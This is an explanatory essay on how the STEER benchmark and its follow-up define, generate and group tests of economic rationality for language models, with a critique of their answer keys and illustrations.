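# Elements of economic rationality for language model agents: how they are defined, grouped and made to depend on one another

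## Rational choice in economics, and language models as decision makers

Economic rationality is the standard by which economists judge whether an agent decides well. An agent meets it when its choices are consistent with one another and serve its own goals, whatever those are. For more than a century, economists, philosophers and psychologists have stated the standard as axioms and recorded how people fall short of it. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply both kinds of work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now let these systems buy, sell and negotiate for them. One approach is to divide the standard into small parts and test a model on each. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt so far and lists 64 parts, which it calls elements of rationality.

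### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives language models choices such as $5 for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of nothing. Economists use a preference relation to describe how an agent ranks such options. They write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B.

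A utility function u gives each option a number that matches the ranking: u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. As long as every option is a sure thing, only the order of the numbers matters, and 1, 2, 3 does the job as well as 1, 2, 300. The sizes start to matter once there is risk. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The gamble is one, and so is the certain $5, with a single outcome of probability 1. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

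EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Which option has the higher expected utility depends on u. If utility equals the amount of money, u(x) = x, the sure $5 has an expected utility of 5 and the gamble has 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the agent should gamble. This agent is risk neutral, which Collins defines in *Expected utility theory* as being indifferent between a gamble and its expected value in cash. If instead u(x) = √x, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The sure $5 then has an expected utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has 0.1 × 10 = 1, so this agent is risk averse and should take the $5.

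Both agents maximize expected utility, so neither has made a mistake. The question has no single right answer until someone specifies the utility function. Anyone who marks "take the gamble" as correct is assuming risk neutrality, which the theory does not require.

The numbers in u can be worked out from the agent's choices between lotteries, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The method sets the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1, then varies the chance of winning the $100 until the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain $5. That chance is the utility of $5. It is 5% for the risk-neutral agent and about 22% for the square-root agent. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, as it is with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are set, the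 agent's choices determine all the other utilities.

All of this assumes that an agent should rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave an argument for this in the 1940s, starting from four conditions on the preference relation, none of which involves utility. Below, pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and A, B and C can themselves be lotteries.

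1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
2. Transitivity: the ranking does not go in circles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
4. Mixture independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For every C and every p greater than 0 and at most 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

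Continuity guarantees that probabilities like the 5% and the 22% above exist. A coin toss added before the original choice takes effect illustrates the fourth axiom. On heads the agent gets the option it picked, and on tails it gets a coffee mug whichever option it picked. An agent that preferred the gamble without the coin toss should therefore still prefer it with the toss. Most authors call this axiom simply "independence". The longer name distinguishes it from menu independence, the separate property that adding another option to those on offer doesn't change the ranking of the original options.

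Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything or contain an explicit utility function. The theorem also doesn't limit which outcomes the utility function ranks highly. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a language model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and terrible goals.

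### How people should choose, and how they do choose

The axioms belong to normative decision theory, which studies how an agent ought to choose, whereas descriptive decision theory studies how people actually choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility theory still has wide support as a norm, but researchers no longer generally accept it as a description of human behaviour.

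The French economist Maurice Allais produced the most famous piece of evidence in 1953, with two hypothetical choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, and both choices sound sensible.

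Preferring the sure $1 million in Allais's first choice and the chance of $5 million in his second violates mixture independence. With 89% probability, both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In the remaining 11%, both choices offer the same options, $1 million for sure or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Under this axiom, the 89% that the options share should make no difference, so anyone who strictly prefers the million in the first choice should also prefer it in the second. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 subjects chose the way Allais had predicted. Some philosophers and economists conclude that these people erred, while others see nothing irrational in their choices and think the axiom is wrong.

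Psychologists and economists have since documented many such patterns. People keep putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent on it (the sunk cost fallacy). They demand more to give up an object than they would have paid to get it (the endowment effect). They expect a fair coin to come up tails after a run of heads (the gambler's fallacy).

Having both the norm and the catalogue makes it much easier to test a language model. The norm supplies the correct answer, and the catalogue supplies scenarios that experimenters have already tried on people, along with the wrong answer people tend to give in each. Models can be expected to make some of the same errors because, as Raman and colleagues point out, they learn from text written by humans, which contains human reasoning and its biases.

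The evidence so far is mixed on how far this expectation holds. Tak and colleagues ran many of the classic experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found little of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, a reversed endowment effect, and an almost total aversion to gambles with unknown odds, which exaggerates a human bias. Known human biases seem to help in deciding where to look for a model's errors, but not much in predicting what those errors will be.

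### How a language model produces an answer

The theory above is about agents that choose. A language model produces text, and it does so one piece at a time. The input is a prompt, for example a description of the two options from earlier, with the certain $5 as option A and the gamble as option B, ending in the words "I choose Option". Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From this sequence the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, with uᵢ for the logit of token i and τ for a setting called temperature, the probability that token i comes next is

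P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is known as sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token.

Temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose the logit for "A" is 1, the logit for "B" is 2, and the logits for all other tokens are low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "B", the gamble, about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and falls to 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "B" every time. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and how often it does depends on the temperature the user or developer chose. Raman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their tests, which removes this source of variation but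 also hides whether the second-best answer came close.

Economists will recognize the softmax as the formula in Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, a standard statistical model of human choice. In that model, a person's utility for an option plays the role that the logit plays here. This is why Buchanan and Foster use the letter u and think one can study a model's preferences by reading its logits directly.

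A model can also write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and a reasoning model is one trained to do this. The model computes logits in the same way as before, but the text it computes them from now includes the reasoning it has written so far. If it has just written that 10% of $100 is $10 and that $10 is more than $5, the logits for "A" and "B" at the end will reflect that arithmetic.

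Whether a model reasons before answering can greatly affect how rational it looks. Tak and colleagues tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that they complied more often when they reasoned first. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B also behaved almost like a risk-neutral agent, switching sharply from the sure amount to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became larger. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks, allowing them a single token and no reasoning, and found that all twelve were risk averse. The two studies used different tasks and models, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation, but it still seems unwise to describe a model's attitude to risk without saying how it was elicited.

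### Why test language models as decision makers

Whether language models choose rationally has recently become a practical question, because their choices can now cost people money. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes agents that use software tools to place trades, set prices or wages and allocate resources, and treats such consequential actions as part of what makes a model an economic agent. Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that Meta's Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper, although most consumers say that they do not trust AI with their money. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment *Project Deal*, Claude models bought, sold and haggled for the company's employees in a week-long office marketplace, with an AI agent on both sides of each deal.

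When an agent negotiates for a firm, its offers and concessions become the terms of the contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that a firm can use such agents to bargain with suppliers it could never afford to deal with one by one, and that any systematic error then repeats across all of those contracts. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) reviews experiments in simulated markets in which shopping agents overspent, agreed to unreasonable transactions or showed systematic biases in what they bought.

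Buchanan and Foster argue that ordinary benchmarks do not test economic rationality, even though models do very well on hard problems in mathematics and programming. A benchmark problem usually has a known correct answer. The right choice between a safer and a more profitable investment depends on somebody's preferences, and a person who hands the decision to a model can't spell out those preferences for every case that will come up. A model could therefore reason well and still have no stable preferences, and its owner could lose money as a result. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a counterparty can keep charging it a small fee to swap what it has for something it prefers, until its owner's money runs out. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who found that inconsistent preferences in language models are directly open to this kind of exploitation.

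An agent that passes such tests could still be unsafe to deploy. It can raise a lot of revenue by breaking the law, which is why *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* measures compliance separately from economic skill.

STEER, which Raman and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, was an early attempt at a broad test of economic rationality in language models. Existing tests of decision making either covered particular settings, such as a video game or a narrow financial task, or combined tasks that language researchers had studied for other reasons. Raman and colleagues instead went through the literature on how agents should choose, listed what rational choice requires, from basic arithmetic to game theory and the theory of collective decisions, and then wrote questions. They tested 14 models, the best of which was GPT-4 Turbo, so the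 scores are now out of date. The list has dated less, and a year later some of the same researchers extended the method in *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), which divides the economics of supply and demand into 58 further elements and tests 27 models on them.

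## What an element of rationality is and how it gets a right answer

STEER's 64 elements range from simple arithmetic to the design of auctions. Raman and colleagues define an element of rationality as a measurable capability that an economically rational agent can exhibit, and they include only elements for which "some notion of a 'right answer' is well defined". Each element has a definition and an example, which they call an illustration. The tests are multiple-choice questions that describe a situation and offer several options, exactly one of which is correct. The requirement of a single correct answer is hard to meet because economic theory often allows several answers to the same question.

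### Where the right answer comes from

In the easiest cases, the theory has a clear recommendation and the question includes everything the model needs to apply it. One STEER question describes two jobs. Job P pays $82,500 a year with no bonus, and Job Q pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The model has to pick the job with the higher expected salary, which is Job Q at $75,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $85,000. Job Q is the right answer even though a cautious person could sensibly take Job P, because the criterion is expected salary.

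When other people are involved, the best action usually depends on what they do, and the theory may not single out one action as rational. Raman and colleagues therefore name a solution concept in the question, which is a formal definition of what counts as a solution to a game. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In one example, two drivers are heading towards each other. Each gets 20 if both go left or both go right, and −20 otherwise. Game theory doesn't determine which side a driver should pick. But "both left" is a Nash equilibrium and "one left, one right" is not, so a question that asks for the equilibrium has one right answer if "both right" isn't also an option.

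A strategy is dominated if another strategy gives a higher payoff against every action the opponent could take. A rational player never uses a dominated strategy. For example, a player might choose between actions X and Y. If the opponent plays X, the player gets 93.08 from X and 0.34 from Y. If the opponent plays Y, the player gets 74.93 from X and −75.94 from Y. X is better in both cases, so the player can rule out Y without predicting what the opponent will do.

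An axiom can also determine the right answer. In one example, all 100 voters in a community prefer Proposal M to Proposal U, yet U becomes the final decision. The model has to judge whether this satisfies Pareto efficiency, the axiom that a group should prefer M to U if all its members do. The right answer is that it doesn't. Economists have proved that no voting method can have every property they would like, but models can still be tested on one axiom at a time.

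Finally, Raman and colleagues turn the opposites of well-known human biases into elements, such as "Avoidance of Sunk Cost Fallacy". In the illustration, a project has already cost $500,000. Finishing it would cost another $800,000 and bring in $700,000. The right answer is to abandon it, because going on would lose a further $100,000. The $500,000 is spent either way, so it should not affect the decision.

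### The default answer key

Many questions would still have more than one defensible answer, so Raman and colleagues adopted a default. The answer key, meaning the set of responses that a test counts as rational, always follows the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Where the axioms allow several answers, the key also assumes that utility is linear in money, which makes the ideal agent risk neutral. They chose this key to give readers a simple reference point, and they don't believe it is right in every circumstance. Users can decide how to grade a model, so someone who wants it to stand in for people in an experiment could reward it for reproducing human biases.

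The assumption of linear utility alone determines some answers. The example for "Avoidance of Risk-Averse Behavior" offers a choice between a guaranteed return of $10,000 and a 50% chance of $25,000. The gamble is the right choice under the default key because its expected return is $12,500. The square-root agent from the previous section would take the $10,000 and get the question wrong, so a low score on this element may just mean that a model is cautious, which many investors would want.

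The same assumption can matter when no money is at stake. One question compares drug X, which has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500, with drug Y, which has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. On average, X saves 525 patients and harms 325, while Y saves 500 and harms 500, so X looks better on both measures. But a decision maker who cares only about whether the drug works at all would choose Y, because it is more likely to save anyone. This choice also maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

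In another illustration, two players bargain over $100. Player A proposes to keep $70 and give Player B $30, and if Player B rejects the split, both get nothing. The intended answer is presumably to accept, since $30 is more than nothing. But this follows only if Player B cares about nothing except their own money, because a player who would rather get nothing than accept an unfair split violates none of the axioms.

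Raman and colleagues also overstate what the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply. They write that the axioms imply freedom from cognitive biases, and therefore time consistency and reference independence (judging outcomes without regard to a starting point). But the axioms only govern how an agent ranks lotteries over outcomes. They don't specify what the outcomes are. If "$10 today" and "$10 in 15 days" count as different outcomes, an agent can give them any utilities and still satisfy the axioms.

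In the example for time consistency, the agent has already chosen $10 today over $20 tomorrow, and must now choose between $10 in 15 days and $20 in 16 days. Switching to the $20 is the classic sign of inconsistency, but it violates none of the four axioms. Ruling it out requires the further assumption that postponing both payments by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Even with that assumption, it is unclear which answer should count as right. The agent must choose the $10 to be consistent with its earlier choice. But under STEER's definition of the element, it should also avoid preferring an early reward to a larger later one when waiting would bring more utility overall, which seems to favour the $20.

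### Computing, knowing a rule and being consistent

Raman and colleagues use "element" for three different things: doing a calculation, knowing which rule applies, and giving answers that are consistent with one another. They don't draw this distinction, but a score is hard to interpret without it.

Many elements only require a calculation. In one illustration, a patient has a 40% chance of recovery, with a utility of 50 for recovery and 15 for non-recovery, and the model has to work out the expected utility (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 15 = 29). In another, the model has to find the winner of an election under the Borda count, in which a candidate among three gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. The answer doesn't depend on the model's own preferences, so these elements are the easiest to mark. The illustrations can still contain mistakes. In one, the model has to name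 the winner of an election under Copeland's method, which gives candidates a point for each rival they beat head to head, but candidates A and B have two victories each, so the election is a tie.

Elements about auctions mostly require the model to know a rule. In one, a seller has to pick the type of auction that will bring in the most revenue. According to STEER's definition, the seller should use a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, if the bidders are risk averse. If they are risk seeking, the seller should use a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, or an ordinary auction with rising bids. A model could derive this rule or remember it from a textbook. The example has one risk-seeking, one risk-neutral and one risk-averse bidder, a mixture that the definition doesn't cover.

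Consistency depends on how several answers fit together. In an example of menu independence, a model first chooses between Phone A, which has a quality of 90 and costs $1,000, and Phone B, which has a quality of 100 and costs $1,250. The shop assistant then mentions Phone C, which has a quality of 80 and costs $1,100, and the model chooses again. Phone C is worse than Phone A and costs more, so it shouldn't change the model's choice. Either A or B is a reasonable first choice, and the second choice is wrong only if it differs from the first. This makes it hard to write a question with exactly one correct option.

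One solution is to write the earlier choices into the question, as several of STEER's illustrations do. The one for transitivity describes someone who would rather play tennis than run, and would rather run than swim. The model is asked whether this person would rather play tennis or swim, and the right answer is tennis. The model has to deduce this from the two stated preferences, but it never has to express a preference of its own.

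A model could therefore answer every question of this kind correctly and still have circular preferences, while a model with transitive preferences could fail, for example if it liked swimming best and answered for itself. The version for lotteries has the same limitation. The model is given a ranking in which a 62% chance of Italian food is preferred to a 69% chance of Mexican food, which is preferred to an 11% chance of Japanese food, and must say which further preference would be consistent. It can ignore the percentages, although they make the question look like one about risk.

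To test a model's own preferences, a researcher would have to leave the preferences out of the prompt. The researcher could ask the model to choose between tennis and running, running and swimming, and tennis and swimming in separate conversations, then check whether the answers form a circle. Three activities allow eight possible sets of answers, and only two of them are circular. A model that picks at random would pass 75% of the time, so one such test shows very little. With ten activities and all 45 pairs, a random model would have about a one in ten million chance of avoiding a circle.

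Deduction from stated preferences is worth testing because a shopping agent has to apply what its customer has told it, but deducing correctly isn't evidence that the agent has coherent preferences of its own.

### The reflection effect

The reflection effect is people's tendency to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to gamble when they stand to lose. STEER illustrates this with two questions. In the first, the agent chooses between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. In the second, it chooses between losing $50 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $100. An agent shows the bias if it takes the sure $50 in the first question and gambles in the second. Raman and colleagues treat this as an inconsistent attitude to risk and make avoiding it an element.

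The default key doesn't provide an answer to either question. Both options are worth $50 on average in the question about gains and −$50 in the question about losses, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them and could give any combination of answers, including the biased one.

Without risk neutrality, the axioms alone allow the pattern that people show, which is to prefer the sure gain but gamble on the loss. If u(0) = 0, an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers the sure gain when u(50) > ½u(100), and prefers to gamble on the loss when ½u(−100) > u(−50). A single utility function can satisfy both conditions, such as one where u(x) is √x for gains and −√|x| for losses. The sure gain then has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble an expected utility of 5, while the sure loss has a utility of −7.07 and the gamble an expected utility of −5.

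Such an agent can be reasonable. Suppose a tenant has exactly enough money for this month's rent and will be evicted if any of it is missing. Losing $50 is about as bad as losing $100, so it makes sense to prefer an even chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50, since the gamble leaves a 50% chance of keeping the home. The same tenant might also prefer a certain extra $50 to an even chance of $100. Calling these choices inconsistent assumes that people should be risk averse at every level of wealth, or risk seeking at every level, which the axioms don't require.

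An agent is inconsistent if it answers the same question differently because of its wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) point out that the rational theory of choice assumes description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a choice should produce the same ranking. A test could first offer the agent $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, then give it $100 and offer a choice between losing $60 for certain and a 50% chance of losing all $100. Both times, the options are to end up with $40 for certain or to take an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the agent cares only about the money it ends up with, it should choose the same way both times. If it is also risk-neutral, the right answer is to gamble both times.

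When GPT-4 Turbo explained its reasoning before answering, its score on the reflection-effect element rose from 0.39 to 0.87, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. If the test questions resembled the illustration, the higher score may only mean that the model treated risk the same way for gains and losses more often, not that it made better decisions.

### Ellsberg's urn

The illustration for ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones, contains a clear mistake. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets, all with the same prize. In the table, b is the number of black balls.

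| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Number of winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 30 |
| B | black | b |
| C | not red (black or yellow) | 60 |
| D | not black (red or yellow) | 90 − b |

According to the illustration, many people choose A over B and D over C. Raman and colleagues call this inconsistent, reasoning that choosing A implies a belief that there are fewer than 30 black balls and choosing D implies a belief that there are more.

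They are right that A is better than B if b is less than 30. But D is better than C if 90 − b is more than 60, which also means b is less than 30, so the two choices are consistent. Someone who thinks there are 20 black balls would count 30 winning balls for A against 20 for B, and 70 for D against 60 for C, and should choose A and D.

The true pattern is choosing A over B and C over D, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Choosing A over B implies that b is less than 30, and choosing C over D implies that b is more than 30, so no belief about the urn can explain both choices. A and C both have known odds.

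Ellsberg also showed that this pattern violates the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms Leonard Savage devised for situations where nobody supplies the probabilities. Adding yellow to the winning colours turns B into C and A into D. A yellow ball wins under both of the new bets, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and anyone who prefers A to B should prefer D to C. STEER therefore uses A and D as its illustration of inconsistent choices, even though Savage's axioms require anyone who chooses A to choose D as well.

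The order of the bets probably explains the mistake. Ellsberg listed "red or yellow" third and "black or yellow" fourth, and reported that people often prefer the first bet to the second and the fourth to the third. The illustration swaps the last two bets but still has people preferring the fourth to the third. The mistake appears in Raman and colleagues' preprint and, in the same words, in the published conference version.

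An error in an example doesn't necessarily affect the test questions. If it did, a model with consistent beliefs would lose marks for "Avoidance of Ambiguity Aversion", and a model that avoided unknown odds would get full marks. Economists and philosophers also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational.

### From a definition to test questions

Raman and colleagues needed far more questions than they could write by hand, so they had GPT-4 Turbo write them. For each element they prepared templates, each containing instructions about what makes a good question, such as giving every outcome a probability, and one example. The example for the sunk cost fallacy is about a factory, with placeholders for the original forecast of its value, the money already spent, the new lower forecast, and the cost of finishing. From this template, the model wrote a similar question about a software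 project that has just lost ground to a competitor. The manager should abandon the project if finishing it costs more than the new forecast, regardless of the original forecast and the money already spent.

The templates for an element differ in subject matter, which Raman and colleagues call the domain, and usually in difficulty. Varying the domain revealed, for instance, that GPT-3.5 Turbo committed the sunk cost fallacy most often in questions about investing in medical projects. Difficulty runs from grade 1 to grade 13, though the researchers admit that the grades are somewhat arbitrary. The question about two jobs is at grade 3 because only one job involves chance, while the question about two drugs is at grade 4 because both drugs do.

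The result was 24,500 multiple-choice questions for 49 of the 64 elements. A program removed questions with formatting errors, and two people checked a sample of the rest by hand. They judged 98.54% of the sample valid, with the lowest rate, 97%, for the endowment effect. The sample's size is unclear because the paper gives a total of 2,450 questions, a tenth of the whole, but also describes checking 100 for every combination of element, domain and grade, which would be at least 4,900.

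These checks suggest that the questions are well written, but they can't reliably catch a mistake in the definition or the answer key, because the checkers judged whether each question suited its element. For example, a question that faithfully copied the Ellsberg illustration could have passed. GPT-4 Turbo also both wrote the questions and scored highest on the test, which is a concern because a model may find its own style of question easier.

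Raman and colleagues improved the process for STEER-ME, the 2025 follow-up on supply and demand, and named it auto-STEER. They wrote the first templates by hand and asked a language model, mostly GPT-4o, to rewrite each one for other domains, such as sports or education. They checked every version by hand, since the rewriting sometimes changed the economics of a question. The model then rewrote the versions from up to five perspectives, including first and second person. For example, a question about what Sophie gains from buying textbooks at a given price could become one about John and hockey sticks. The researchers also had a model try to solve the questions, which helped them find errors in the wording.

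After a further round of rewriting there were 30,000 templates. The researchers checked 500 for each element and found 99.88% of them valid. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o to write the templates made no difference to how well models performed, which eases the worry that a model has an advantage on questions it wrote itself.

The biggest change is that a program now calculates the correct answers, after filling in each question's placeholders with random but sensible numbers, so that demand falls as prices rise, for example. Researchers can therefore produce new questions whenever they suspect that models saw the old ones in training. A model may still find the right option by trying each one in turn. The method works well for elements that require a calculation, but it can't supply an answer key for a model's own preferences, because the model's second choice has to be checked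 for consistency with its first.

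## How the elements are grouped

Raman and colleagues group STEER's elements into settings, and within each setting into modules. A setting is a type of decision environment, such as one agent choosing alone, and a module is a cluster of similar elements. Users can ask for a score on any group, so someone building a medical assistant could score a model only on the decisions it makes alone in medical questions. Such a score is informative only if the elements in the group have something in common, and there is more than one way to choose what that is.

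### STEER's four settings

Each setting is more complex than the one before. Someone selling a car needs arithmetic to compare offers. With two firm offers, the seller only has to know which one they prefer. An offer that might fall through adds risk, and a buyer who bargains adds a second decision maker. If the car belongs to three siblings who disagree about selling it, someone has to combine their wishes into one decision.

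| Setting | What it adds | Modules | Elements defined in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | Basic skills | Arithmetic; optimization; probability; logic; theory of mind | 14 |
| 2. Decisions in single-agent environments | An agent with preferences | Axioms of utility without uncertainty; cognitive biases without uncertainty; axioms of utility with uncertainty; risk-neutral expected utility; cognitive biases with uncertainty | 13 |
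| 3. Decisions in multi-agent environments | Other agents whose choices affect the outcome | Normal form games; extensive form games; incomplete information games; infinitely repeated games; Bayesian games | 14 |
| 4. Decisions on behalf of other agents | Responsibility for a group | Axioms of social choice; social choice; properties in mechanism design; mechanism design | 14 |

Foundations covers skills that the other settings rely on. One is applying Bayes' rule. In the example, Tom, a rugby player, has a 55% chance of scoring a try. He plays lower-ranked teams 27% of the time and scores in 79% of those games. If he has just scored, the probability that he was playing a lower-ranked team is 0.79 × 0.27 / 0.55, or about 39%. Another is theory of mind, which means understanding that others can have different beliefs from one's own. Sam leaves a ball in his basket, and Anne moves it to her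 box while he is out. When Sam returns, he will look in the basket. The skill matters in games because opponents act on what they believe, even when it is false.

The single-agent setting introduces preferences. One of its elements is avoiding the endowment effect. For example, someone who owns a wallet refuses to swap it for a hat. The person then loses the wallet and receives a hat, and a friend offers to trade a wallet for the hat. Someone who prefers wallets to hats should accept. Refusing both trades would suggest that they prefer whatever they already have.

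With several agents, the best action for one can depend on what the others will do. When the agents move in turn, backward induction finds the best action by starting from the last decision and working back. Suppose a small airline is considering entering a route that a large airline serves. If it stays out, it earns nothing and the large airline earns $10 million. If it enters, the large airline can either start a price war or share the route. In a price war, the small airline loses $5 million and the large one earns $1 million. If they share, the small airline earns $4 million and the large one earns $5 million. The large airline decides last, and it would rather earn $5 million than $1 million, so it will share. The small airline should therefore enter, since it will earn $4 million instead of nothing.

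In another Nash equilibrium, the large airline plans a price war and the small one stays out. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, because the large airline never has to fight. Backward induction rules this equilibrium out, since the large airline would be foolish to carry out its threat. This is a good reason to test Nash equilibrium and backward induction separately, as Raman and colleagues do with games of two and three rounds.

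In the last setting, the model has to serve other people's preferences. Social choice theory studies how to combine them, for example with the Borda count. Suppose three of five voters rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second, so B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C, although most voters rank A first. Without C on the ballot, A would win by three votes to two.

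Mechanism design deals with people who might lie about what they want. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's reports into an outcome, and it is incentive compatible if nobody can gain by misreporting. Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values a painting at $100. If the highest rival bid is $80, a bid of $100 wins the painting for $80, and a bid below $80 loses it. A bid above $100 changes the result only if it beats a rival bid that is also above $100, and the bidder then pays more than the painting is worth to them. The bidder therefore can't gain by misreporting, so the auction is incentive compatible. In a first-price auction, an honest winner would pay $100 and gain nothing, so it makes sense to bid less.

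### Where the dividing lines come from

Most of these divisions are standard in textbooks. For decisions by one agent, Raman and colleagues follow Mykel Kochenderfer's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015) in separating certain outcomes from uncertain ones, and axioms from the ways people deviate from them. For the other settings, they cite game theory textbooks by Martin Osborne and by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, and *Multiagent Systems* by Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who also co-wrote STEER. *Multiagent Systems* follows the same order, from games to social choice to mechanism design.

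The theory clearly supports separating certain from uncertain outcomes. Mixture independence and continuity are about lotteries, so they don't apply to choices between sure things, whereas transitivity applies to both. But Raman and colleagues don't always keep the two separate. Their example of completeness is in a module on choices without uncertainty, yet it involves risk. A doctor must choose between Treatment A, which guarantees a moderate improvement (utility 50) with a mild side effect (−10), and Treatment B, which brings a significant improvement (100) with a rare risk of a severe side effect (−50). The question doesn't give the probability of the severe side effect, but the doctor doesn't need it if the utilities can be added, because B is worth at least 50 and A is worth 40. The question therefore tests whether a model can identify the better option, while completeness only requires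 the model to have a preference or be indifferent.

In two settings, the elements are grouped by whether information is known or private. In a normal form game, a table shows everyone's payoffs. In a Bayesian game, each player knows something the others don't, such as how much a painting is worth to that player. The same difference separates social choice, where the voters' rankings are given, from mechanism design, where people may misreport them.

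The names of the modules on Bayesian games and incomplete information are confusing, since economists normally treat Bayesian games as the standard model of incomplete information. The module on incomplete information may be about imperfect information, where players can't see some of the earlier moves. Raman and colleagues cite David Kreps and Robert Wilson's 1982 paper on sequential equilibrium, a solution concept for such games.

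The division between axioms and biases is the least clear of the four, because avoiding a bias often means obeying an axiom. For example, the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, is the usual explanation for the choices Allais described, which violate mixture independence. A model that made the same choices could lose marks in one module for violating the axiom and in another for showing the bias. Other biases don't concern preferences. The gambler's fallacy is a mistake about the probability of independent events, so it would fit just as well under probability in Foundations.

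### Are there 64 elements?

Raman and colleagues announce 64 elements in their preprint but define only 55. The appendix includes examples of six others that they don't define, and the results mention one more, Level-k Reasoning, also without a definition. Including these seven brings the total to only 62.

Level-k reasoning is a theory of how far ahead people think in games. In one well-known game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random, so a level-1 player expects an average of about 50 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects the others to pick 33 and therefore picks 22. The preprint's introduction gives Level-k Reasoning as an example of an element at grade 5, but the published version gives "Dominant Strategies" instead. The researchers may have renamed or dropped Level-k Reasoning without correcting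 the results.

The published version also defines completeness and the avoidance of time inconsistency, which the preprint does not define. The gap therefore looks more like careless editing than a sign that nine elements never existed. It has little effect on the scores, since Raman and colleagues wrote questions for only 49 elements, but it makes it hard to rebuild the full list from the preprint.

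The combined number of elements in STEER and its follow-up, STEER-ME, is also unclear. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker* (2025), an announcement of a talk by Leyton-Brown, gives a total of 124, but STEER's 64 elements and STEER-ME's 58 add up to 122. The 58 excludes six STEER-ME elements in Foundations. Including them would make the total 128, unless some of them are already in STEER.

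### STEER-ME and decisions without strategy

STEER's third setting covers strategic decisions, in which agents have to predict one another's behaviour. But an economy can have millions of agents who never need to do this. Raman and colleagues compare a small farm choosing between wheat and corn with a mobile phone manufacturer, which may have to act strategically when it decides how many phones to make and what to charge. The farm is too small to affect the price of either crop, so it treats market prices as given. Economists call such an agent a price taker.

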